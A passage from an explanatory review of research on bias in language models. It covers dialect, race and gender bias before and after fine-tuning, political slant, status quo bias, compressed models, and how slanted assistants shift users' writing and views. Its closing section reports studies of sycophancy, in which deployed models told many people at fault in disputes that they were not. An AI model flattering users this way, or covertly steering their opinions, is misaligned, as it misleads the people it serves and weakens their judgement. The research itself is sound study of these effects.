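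In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled experiment. They applied three methods of preference training to the base version of Llama 3 8B and one method to Mistral 7B, then repeated the dialect test. The covert associations kept the same overall pattern under every method, while the overt ones changed more. Preference training changed the associations less after instruction tuning, shifting the scores for personality traits by 0.053 on average, compared with 0.175 without instruction tuning.

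Llama 3 associated African American English with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits, and Standard American English with neutral ones. This differs from the uniformly negative stereotype found in older models in 2024, but it is still unequal treatment. Preference training unsurprisingly had a small effect, because judges who compare two answers in Standard English have little chance to express a view about dialect. However, when Barnhart and colleagues translated the preference data into African American English, that did not remove the pattern either.

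A more recent test found that the negative stereotypes persist in fine-tuned models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The models tended to give the African American English versions lower scores for intelligence and politeness and higher scores for aggression. The gaps grew when the models saw both versions together, as they might when ranking job applicants.

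Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found much more positive stereotypes when the prompt named a race. The two results may be compatible, because fine-tuning might have trained the models to avoid negative stereotypes when a prompt names a race, but not when it names only a dialect.

### Explicit and implicit associations

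The comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did not show how much of the change came from fine-tuning. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, which share the same pre-training. They wrote 9,232 prompts about racial stereotypes in two forms. In the explicit form, the model has to rate how far it agrees that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In the implicit form, it has to pair the same words itself. Other prompts used words for guilt and innocence, or pleasant and unpleasant words.

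| Llama 3 70B | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated the bias on one test and increased it on the other, which measured implicit bias. The method might explain some of the increase. The researchers recorded only each model's most likely answer, so a model that preferred the stereotyped pairing with 55% probability on every prompt would score 100%. Base models are also poor at following instructions, and a model that often misunderstands the task will score closer to 50% on both tests. Fine-tuning could have raised the implicit score partly by teaching the model to do the task consistently.

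Sun and colleagues propose another explanation, which they call race blindness. In their view, the fine-tuned model avoids stereotypes when it represents a prompt as being about race. When a prompt is ambiguous, the model represents "black" and "white" as colours, so nothing triggers the caution it learned in fine-tuning.

To test this, they took the internal state for "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt and inserted it into a new prompt that asked whether a blank referred to race or colour. They did this in the smaller Llama 3 8B and calculated

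$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P_{\text{colour}} - \Delta P_{\text{race}},$$

where each $\Delta P$ is the change in the probability of that answer. A positive value means that the inserted state favours "colour". The fine-tuned model scored 0.188, almost the same as when the prompt stated that the words were colours (0.189). The base model scored −0.022, so its state favoured neither meaning by much.

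Pairing "black" with "revolver" may not be a racial stereotype if the model treats "black" as a colour, since many revolvers are black. English also has many phrases that link black with bad things. Sun and colleagues reply that they judge bias from the reader's side, so an association counts if someone could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is defensible for text that people will read, but it makes the 91.4% weaker evidence of prejudice against Black people.

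The results with names support the objection. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the fine-tuned model chose the anti-Black pairing only 38.5% of the time, below chance. When the prompts described "black" and "white" as colours, the figure was 93.6%. The high score therefore seems to come from the colour words, and fine-tuning may even have overcorrected when race was clear.

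The researchers also replaced the fine-tuned 8B model's internal states for "black" and "white" with states from the phrase "Race: black and white". The implicit score fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and the replacement worked best in the early layers. They then fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that treat the ambiguous words as racial, which lowered the score to 42.4%. So the representation of race affects the answer, and making a model more likely to represent race can reduce a stereotype. One drawback was that some versions failed to give a clear answer about 17% of the time after the extra training.

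The theory fits the fine-tuned 8B model less well, because that model agreed with 61.1% of the explicit stereotypes, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. This means the researchers traced the mechanism in a model that didn't have the contrast they wanted to explain, and the larger model might work differently.

### When fine-tuning leaves the association in place

Gender is a simpler case, because "nurse" and "electrician" are not ambiguous in the way "black" is. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, measured encoded and expressed bias with the same prompts, such as "My friend is a nurse". They took three models that were already assistants and fine-tuned them further on more than 12,000 examples meant to reduce bias. Their experiment therefore tests an additional debiasing stage, not the whole change from base model to assistant.

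For expressed bias, they generated 60 continuations per occupation and counted how many described a woman ($n_F$), a man ($n_M$) or someone of unstated gender ($n_N$). The score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{n_F - n_M}{n_F + n_M + n_N}.$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, the score for "electrician" went from −0.90 to −0.17. The fine-tuned model wrote more gender-neutral text, which could explain the change without many more female electricians. For example, ten men, no women and 50 people of unstated gender would give a score of −0.17. Thaler and colleagues left gender-neutral texts out of their Dolma audit, so by their method the electricians in this example would all be male.

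To measure encoded bias, the researchers found the direction in the model's internal space that separates words such as "she" and "he", then measured where each occupation lay along it. Debiasing brought the occupations somewhat closer together, but they remained further apart than they would be along most random directions. Their order also changed little, and it still matched the bias in the text the model had written before debiasing.

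When the researchers removed this direction from the original model's internal states, a summary score for how strongly its text divided occupations by gender fell from 0.44 to 0.08. This shows the model uses the encoded association when it writes. Earlier comparisons, such as those by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, found little correlation between encoded and expressed bias. Bouchouchi and colleagues suspect this was because those comparisons measured the two kinds of bias with different prompts and data.

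They also asked the debiased model to describe each person as people would have in the 1950s, reflecting the gender roles of the time. The score rose to 0.39, almost its original level. They interpret this as a suppressed bias returning. But they had requested stereotypes, which a model that knows anything about the 1950s should be able to supply, so the result is better evidence that the model kept its knowledge than that ordinary users are at risk.

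Debiasing reduced the bias in short reading exercises for English learners from 0.28 to 0.08 but, more worryingly, failed to reduce it in bedtime stories about the same occupations. Kondapally and colleagues had a similar problem when they fine-tuned a model to rate both dialects equally. The fine-tuning helped for some traits when the model was given one tweet at a time, but less consistently when it was given two.

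After fine-tuning, what a model writes can still reflect the bias it encodes. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) compared three models and found the closest match between encoded and expressed gender stereotypes in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, not in its base version. Expressed bias can also run opposite to encoded bias, rather than being a milder version of it. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) examined models that answer questions about pictures. When a worker's gender was unclear, several models encoded a florist or nurse as female but answered "male" when they had to choose. The base models already had the imbalance, and fine-tuning amplified it.

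### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can look for bias in those steps as well as in the answers. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words more slowly when the instructions contradict a familiar association. They told models to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family", or the reverse, and counted the reasoning tokens the models used. Since the instructions determine the right answer, the test measures how much reasoning a model needs to reach it.

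OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens, on average, when the instructions went against the usual association. Three other models showed the same tendency in most of the ten tests. But all of the models also used more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. The extra reasoning seems to reflect how unexpected an instruction is, and a social stereotype is only one reason an instruction might be unexpected.

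Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite on most tests of race and gender, using more tokens on the stereotyped pairings. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals were of pairings that contradicted a stereotype, while 84% of Claude's were of pairings that matched one. Lee and Lai think safety training is the likely cause of Claude's unusual results, but they couldn't test this because they had no versions from before that training. Claude often recognised the test, but this alone doesn't explain the pattern, because it did so most often on the counter-stereotypical pairings, where it tended to use fewer tokens. All five models are now old.

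Reasoning can also change a bias without further training. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that turning reasoning on reduced bias in word associations in some cases. However, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found implicit bias in all ten models they tested and no significant benefit from reasoning. Where reasoning does reduce bias, a developer who compared a base model without reasoning to a fine-tuned assistant with reasoning would wrongly credit fine-tuning with the whole improvement.

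### Why the findings seem to conflict

Studies disagree on whether fine-tuning leaves a bias unchanged, hides it or reverses it. Much of the disagreement arises because they use different tests.

| Test | Measure | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probabilities (Yahia and colleagues) | Stereotyped sentence is more likely | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| Free text (Thaler and colleagues) | Women's share compared with the corpus | −8.5 points | +27.1 points |
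| Forced pairing (Sun and colleagues) | "Black" goes with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |
| Rating a statement (Sun and colleagues) | Agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |

A single change to a model could produce several of these results. Suppose a base model writes "she" for 20% of engineers and 90% of nurses. The odds of "she" are 0.25 for engineers and 9 for nurses, so they are 36 times as high for nurses. Now suppose that fine-tuning multiplies the odds of "she" by six for every occupation:

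| | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who are "she" | 20% | 60% |
| Nurses who are "she" | 90% | 98% |
| Odds for nurses divided by odds for engineers | 36 | 36 |

A count of the engineers in the model's stories will show that fine-tuning reversed the skew. But when the model must make one person the engineer and the other the nurse, the result depends only on the ratio between the two occupations' male-to-female odds, and it will still favor a male engineer and a female nurse by 36 to 1. The distance between the two occupations in the model's internal space might not change either, and someone who measured it could reasonably conclude that fine-tuning had hidden the bias.

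Real changes vary more across occupations, as in the Dolma study, but the example shows how fine-tuned models can write about more women overall while still ranking occupations in a stereotyped order. For gender and occupations, the order seems to come mainly from pre-training, and fine-tuning strongly affects the overall share of women.

Sentence tests can also miss a change because they usually record only which of two sentences is more likely. A stereotyped sentence that drops from four times as likely as its counterpart to 1.5 times as likely still counts as a stereotype. If the odds of "he" over "she" in a story changed in the same way, the share of "she" would double from 20% to 40%. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yahia and colleagues also measured the size of the preference and found only modest changes. Fine-tuning mostly trains a model to write answers to requests,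 and it may change those answers without much changing the probabilities of sentences that someone else wrote.

Forced-choice tests can overstate a change in bias. If a model's probability of choosing the stereotype rises only from 49% to 51%, its most likely answer still flips to the stereotype. These tests also rule out the neutral answers that a fine-tuned model might give in ordinary use.

These studies differ in more than their tests. Sun and colleagues studied race in a 70-billion-parameter model, while Thaler and colleagues studied gender in a model a tenth the size, and the models' developers used different fine-tuning data. None of these teams ran sentence probabilities, free text and forced choices on the same models before and after each stage. Researchers could now do so with the intermediate versions of Olmo 3.

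## How bias distorts what models say

Users encounter bias in a model's answers, whichever stage of training it comes from. It can be hard to spot in a single answer, which may contain nothing false and still be part of a lopsided pattern across many answers.

### Omission

Omission is a systematic shortage of some group, fact or viewpoint in a model's output.

*Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) analyzes 23,800 stories about talking animals written by six models. In each prompt, an animal said it had to go somewhere, such as a river or a kitchen, and the model continued the story in up to three sentences. The prompts never gave the animal's gender, so the researchers classified the stories by their pronouns. In 57.2% of the stories, the model used "it" or avoided pronouns. The animal was male in 40.6% and female in 2.2%. Only two stories used "they" for a single animal.

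For comparison, 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism site, had earlier completed almost the same story. The last column of the table leaves out the ungendered animals.

| | Ungendered | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
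| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

The people's stories were all set at a river, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories. Of those, 31.6% had a male animal and 2.8% had a female one. That is about a fifth fewer male animals than in the people's stories, and about four fifths fewer female ones.

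In an account published by the University of Washington (2026), Walsh suggests that AI companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias and have almost erased female animals as a result. The differences between the models don't clearly support this explanation. Olmo 3 used the most neutral wording, but its ratio of female to male animals was the closest to people's, while GPT-5.1 used the least neutral wording and wrote hardly any female animals. The study also tested only finished assistants, so it can't show whether fine-tuning introduced the neutral wording, though testing Olmo 3's intermediate versions could.

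It is also debatable whether ungendered text is neutral, because readers may supply a gender themselves. In the stories, 96.3% of the birds were ungendered, and "it" is an ordinary English word for a bird. Publishers Weekly describes a 1987 study in which mothers reading aloud to their children called ungendered animals male 95% of the time. If parents did the same with these stories, about 95% of all the animals would end up male. The study is nearly forty years old and parents may have changed, but it suggests that children can hear about mostly male animals even when the text doesn't specify a gender.

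### Political slant

Political slant is a systematic lean towards one side's positions or arguments on contested issues. In June 2026 *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots political questions and checked whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% and presented both sides in the other 93%.

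Two chatbots that their makers promote as alternatives to "woke" AI also leaned left. Arya, from the right-wing platform Gab, gave only left-leaning arguments in 50% of its answers, and xAI's Grok 4.3 in 40%. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its competitors, or even from their outputs. On trans rights, however, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments. This matches Elon Musk's public position, and xAI may have intervened deliberately to produce this result.

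Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer ran an earlier academic study similar to the *Post*'s test, but had readers do the scoring. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and asked 10,007 Americans to compare the answers in pairs. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that readers saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

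Google's models came out as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted in both tests, even though the tests used different versions of the models and their methods could easily have disagreed. An answer with one argument from each side counts as balanced in the *Post*'s test, but a reader may still find it slanted because of its tone or because one argument is much stronger. Hall and colleagues also found that a simple instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less left-leaning, especially to Republicans. Much of the slant therefore seems to be a default that developers or users can change without retraining the model.

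Whether a one-sided answer is biased depends on the question. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Facts alone can't settle that question, so an answer that leaves out one side is clearly slanted. But The Decoder points out that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus. On those questions, a one-sided answer may be accurate, but the *Post*'s percentages count it the same way as a slanted one.

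### Preference for existing policy

People often favour an option because it is already in place, which psychologists call status quo bias. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested chatbots for it with dilemmas about climate policy. In an example from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate. The pause would reduce the emissions the turbines save by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. If the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

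The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. They presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which gave 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. On average, the chatbots recommended going ahead with about 70% of existing plans and 34% of new ones. Since the trade-offs were identical, a consistent chatbot would have recommended both at the same rate.

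ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a recommendation to go ahead were 7.5 times as high for existing plans. The overall percentages imply a smaller ratio:

$$\frac{0.70/0.30}{0.34/0.66} \approx 4.5.$$

The figures probably differ because the higher one compares answers within each scenario. Pooling scenarios that get very different answers tends to shrink an odds ratio.

Part of the effect could come from the wording. In the turbine example, "no" preserves the existing situation both times, so a model that tends to say "no" would appear to have status quo bias. PsyPost reports on a study of moral dilemmas in which framing a question for a "yes" or a "no" changed models' answers but not people's. However, the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that the models answered "yes" to 70% of existing plans, which a general lean towards "no" couldn't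 explain.

Evidence of the bias was weaker in everyday advice. The chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway, where the cars are popular, than to users in Canada. In both countries, though, they recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them. Their advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the bias.

Wynes and colleagues worry that this tendency to favour the status quo will slow action on climate change, because current habits produce high emissions. But it would also protect a carbon tax that a government had already introduced. An existing policy can deserve some extra weight, since repealing it has costs and its effects are better known. Wynes gives proven medical advice as an example of when favouring the status quo might be very good. A chatbot that recommends a standard treatment over an untested one because doctors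 already use it probably helps the patient.

### Unequal quality

Some users get less accurate, complete or respectful answers than others who ask for the same thing, often depending on how they write. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier findings. In 2024, Eve Fleisig and others found that ChatGPT's replies to minority varieties of English were more stereotyping and demeaning than its replies to standard ones. In 2025, Reusens and others found that models' accuracy varied with whether the user was a native speaker, and that telling a model whether the user was one affected its answers, even when what it was told was false.

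Quality also varies between languages. In *Job Unfair*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2025) studied how nine models completed sentences about jobs in English and Italian, and checked 4,500 of the texts by hand. The models had trouble with gender-neutral expressions, especially in Italian. This is partly because many Italian job titles and adjectives have a masculine or feminine form. Developers who rely on neutral wording to avoid stereotypes may find it works less well for Italian users.

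Answers can differ between users without being faulty. A person learning English, for example, may welcome shorter sentences and simpler words. A simpler answer is worse only if it leaves out something the person needed or gets it wrong.

Marcuzzi and colleagues tested whether learners' mistakes also make a model's answers more stereotyped. They took standard bias tests and added errors in prepositions, verbs, spelling and words such as "the". They changed between 5% and 30% of the words, compared with 10–20% in real learners' writing. One of the tests, WinoBias, asks which of two workers a pronoun refers to. Its bias score is the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit a gender stereotype and sentences that contradict one:

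$$B = \text{Acc}_{\text{pro}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{anti}}.$$

When 20% of the words contained errors, the accuracy of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model fell by 3.0 points on the stereotypical sentences and by 7.3 points on the others. This widened the accuracy gap between the two groups from 16.0 to 20.4 points. In the other four models, the gap widened by 2.6 to 3.7 points.

For example, in one test sentence a carpenter stops a housekeeper "and helped him", so "him" must be the housekeeper. Mistral's model identified the housekeeper in all ten attempts. After the researchers added errors to the sentence, it chose the carpenter in eight attempts out of ten, and in one of them explained that "housekeeper" usually refers to a woman. When the sentence had the same errors but used "her", the model was right every time. The sentence was therefore still readable, but the errors had made the model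 rely more on the stereotype and less on the grammar.

Other results support this explanation. Preposition errors, which often obscure who did what, had the largest effect on WinoBias. Errors in the general instructions usually had no effect, because the instructions contain no information about the people in the sentence. Marcuzzi and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on text with errors, using a task that avoided explicit gender words and the occupations in WinoBias. After this training, prompt errors increased the model's bias less than before on WinoBias and not at all on a question-answering test.

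The effects were weaker and less consistent for race and religion. A program generated the errors, and it doesn't imitate some mistakes that real learners make, such as unusual word order. All five models had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may be less affected by errors. In this study, the larger Qwen models had smaller gaps than the smaller ones, but errors widened the gaps by about the same amount in both.

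### Over-correction

Attempts to reduce a bias can overcorrect and create a bias in the other direction. Finkley and colleagues mention a study by Spillner in which ChatGPT's stories overrepresented women in some male-dominated fields. The preference-trained OLMo model also shifted its portrayal of engineering from mostly male to mostly female.

In its test, the *Post* asked chatbots whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying that expansion could strengthen the US economy. This is probably a side effect of giving both sides on almost every question. Whether it is a distortion depends on what the user wants. A student preparing for a debate needs the argument, and stating it is not the same as endorsing it. But someone who wants to know whether conquest is acceptable could come away thinking the question is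 much more open than it is.

The learner-error study found another possible case. One of its tests describes an advantage, such as a benefit or an opportunity, and has the model choose who receives it. Even with error-free prompts, all five models favoured women over men. The score is

$$B = \frac{n_{\text{women}} - n_{\text{men}}}{n_{\text{women}} + n_{\text{men}}},$$

so Mistral's score of 0.371 means that it chose the woman about 69% of the time. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.008, which is almost an even split. Errors in the prompt strengthened the preference for women in most of the models, although the increase was rarely statistically significant.

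Excessive fine-tuning might explain such results, but this test included no base models, so the preference could have another source. Calling the fine-tuning excessive also assumes that the right result is an even split. Someone who thinks decisions should make up for past discrimination might accept some preference for women, though probably not one that varies with the user's spelling.

### Why tests disagree

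Bias tests often give different results for the same model, partly because some force it to choose. BBQ, a widely used question-answering test, describes two people without saying which of them did something, then asks who did it. The correct answer is "unknown", one of three options in the original test. Marcuzzi and colleagues removed that option to make the models choose between a stereotyped answer and its opposite.

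Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 90 questions out of 100, gives the stereotyped answer to 6 and the opposite answer to 4. A user would see a stereotype 6% of the time. If the same model has to choose every time and keeps the same ratio, it will give 60 stereotyped answers. Forcing a choice makes a weak leaning easier to detect, but the test that allows "unknown" is closer to what users see.

Political quizzes are similarly limited because few users ask a chatbot to take one. Brookings gave seven chatbots quizzes that place people on a partisan scale. Hall and colleagues instead wrote realistic questions, arguing that slant is hard to gauge without an actual use. A left-right quiz score also can't show how a model will handle other political tasks, such as labelling news articles. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models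 often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.

Open answers are more realistic but harder to score, because someone has to decide what counts as biased. Pronouns are fairly easy to classify. Finkley and colleagues used a program that agreed closely with their own labels on 200 stories. Deciding whether an argument is left-leaning takes more judgement, and two careful people might label the same answers differently.

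Small changes to a prompt, such as reordering the options, also tend to affect which option a model picks. Marcuzzi and colleagues therefore asked every question with the options in both orders. If the man were always listed first, a preference for the first option could look like a preference for men.

The largest disagreements are between tests of encoded bias and tests of behaviour. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation between the two, but they studied much older models. Newer evidence comes from a change companies often make to a model after training.

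### Compressed models

Companies often compress a model so that it runs faster and on cheaper hardware. The most popular method, quantization, stores the model's numbers less precisely, for example with 4 or 8 bits each instead of 16. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with their compressed versions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B at 3 bits, the most severe compression in the study.

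| Test | Original | 3-bit version | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probabilities: stereotyped sentence is more likely | 73.4% | 66.7% | 50% |
| Question answering: bias when the text gives no answer | 3.8 | 13.0 | 0 |
| General knowledge: correct answers | 63.1% | 42.6% | 100% |

Compression made the model's answers considerably more biased, although a comparison of sentence probabilities alone would show less bias. The loss of precision could explain both results. Small random changes to a model's numbers would obscure the difference in probability between two similar sentences, which moves the sentence-probability score towards 50%. They would also make the model worse at understanding a question, and the experiments with learners' errors suggest that models then rely more on stereotypes. The WinoBias results fit this explanation. The compressed models generally became less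 accurate overall, while the accuracy gap between stereotypical and other sentences tended to widen, so they must have lost more accuracy on sentences that contradict a stereotype.

Compression doesn't always have this effect. At 3 bits, the bias score of Qwen2.5 14B on the same question-answering test stayed at 2.2. Another method lowered Llama's score to 2.3 but also made the model much less accurate. The compressed models produced less toxic text, but they failed to answer more often. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the smaller differences may not be reliable.

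Storing the numbers with 8 bits, a much milder compression, barely affected general knowledge in most cases, but all three 8-bit versions of Llama scored 1.5 to 2.1 points higher for bias in question answering than the original. A company that tested its compressed model only on factual questions would have missed this increase.

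## How biased answers change what users believe and write

When a model gives a biased answer, a user may adopt its wording, accept its argument, or learn a biased rule from it and keep applying that rule without the model. Researchers have tested all three effects in randomised experiments, but in most cases they introduced the bias themselves, usually by secretly instructing a model to take one side. These experiments show what a strongly slanted model can do, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots, whose slants are usually milder.

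Many of these studies report an effect size, $d$, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Several of the effects are around 0.2. At that size, a random person from the group with the biased model would score further in the direction of the model's bias than a random person from the comparison group about 56% of the time, versus 50% if there were no effect.

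### Adopting suggested wording

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

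People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that it is good, and people whose assistant was critical of it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience explains part of this, because the fastest writers' posts shifted the most. But the effect was still 0.34 among people who spent four to six minutes on their posts, compared with 0.5 overall. Most people also did most of the writing themselves. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

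Participants' opinions changed less than their writing did. In a survey later in the same session, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone ($d = 0.22$). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction ($d = 0.19$). Some people may have inferred their opinion from the post they had just written, in which case the change might not last long.

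Several of the same researchers then ran two further experiments, with 2,582 participants, on more divisive issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants' attitudes also moved towards the position of a deliberately biased assistant. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, according to a Particle.news summary, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

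According to Scientific American, the shift towards the assistant's position also occurred in people who used none of the suggested text. People who reject every suggestion probably disagree with the assistant more than average, which should make the shift harder to find among them. Reading the suggestions therefore seems enough to change some people's attitudes.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but a slanted assistant determined which ideas they saw. Someone with mixed feelings about the death penalty might agree both that it risks killing innocent people and that some murderers deserve it. If the assistant suggests only the first point, she could write a one-sided post and still believe everything in it. The study wasn't designed to prove cause and effect, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

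There is less evidence about assistants that weren't deliberately given a slant. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on three political propositions each, as a rating, bullet points or a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT turned each opinion into a finished paragraph, which participants could edit until it reflected their view. They changed only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of the changes were minor. The paragraphs could have been accurate, or people could have let inaccurate ones pass. Either way, any slant in the model's wording would usually have reached the final text. People might edit more carefully if they were writing to a politician under their own name.

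### Accepting an argument

A chatbot can also change people's minds in conversation. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to versions of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. The instructions produced a strong slant. On a standard political test, the neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the statements, the conservative version on 6%, and the liberal version on none.

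In one task, participants acted as a mayor and divided money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They then discussed their budget with a liberal, conservative or neutral model and made a final decision. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut the share for education by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised the share for education by 5.0 points and cut the share for public safety by 6.6. Twelve of the 16 comparisons between a partisan model and the neutral one were statistically significant.

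The results were more mixed when participants asked about obscure policies, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Only five of eight comparisons were significant. On policies that liberals usually support, the conservative model multiplied the odds of a more conservative shift by about four in both parties, but the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one. Fisher and colleagues suggest this is because the neutral model had already moved both parties in a liberal direction. They can't say whether that model was itself slanted or had given participants convincing facts, because the study had no group that didn't talk to a model.

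The partisan models' answers used persuasive techniques similar to the neutral model's but emphasised different considerations. For example, the conservative model's answers focused more on safety and veterans' sacrifices. A user who checked each sentence for errors might therefore find nothing wrong with a slanted answer.

A newer experiment found that a more recent model could be very persuasive when told to persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, asked 2,144 Americans to discuss with GPT-4.1 an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The model was told to argue truthfully for the view of most economists. Among people who received no warning about bias, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale. Some of this fall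 may be ordinary fluctuation, because the researchers chose people who had just expressed at least moderate agreement and had no comparison group that skipped the conversation. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, where few chatbots are told to change a user's mind.

### Flattery in personal advice

Unlike political slant, sycophancy pushes each user towards a view they already hold. It is also common in deployed models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models told 51% of these writers that they were not at fault. The community may have misjudged some disputes, but probably not half of them.

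Cheng and colleagues then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the community. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model instructed either to be sycophantic or not to be. The researchers checked that the sycophantic model endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, so this experiment is closer to ordinary use than the experiments with partisan chatbots.

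People who received sycophantic replies rated themselves as more in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and one point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the real disputes, this willingness fell by about half a point, or 10%. The study measured what people intended to do, so some may have apologised anyway.

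These effects are hard to interpret because the alternative reply in the imagined disputes sided with the community against the user, so the difference combines the effect of support with the effect of criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one instead. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic model did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, but this result suggests that criticism may account for part of the effect they found.

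Ibrahim and colleagues also ran an unusually long experiment. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or had no assigned model. The sycophantic group still preferred friends and family to the model as a source of advice less strongly than the neutral group did, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale ($d = 0.19$). They were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 ($d = 0.20$).

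Several feared effects did not appear. People who used the sycophantic model spent about as much time with others, and felt about as well understood by them, as people who used the neutral model. They were also no less humble about their opinions, and their ratings of themselves relative to the average person were not significantly higher. Sycophancy may therefore do less harm in everyday conversations than in a dispute where someone needs to hear that they are wrong.

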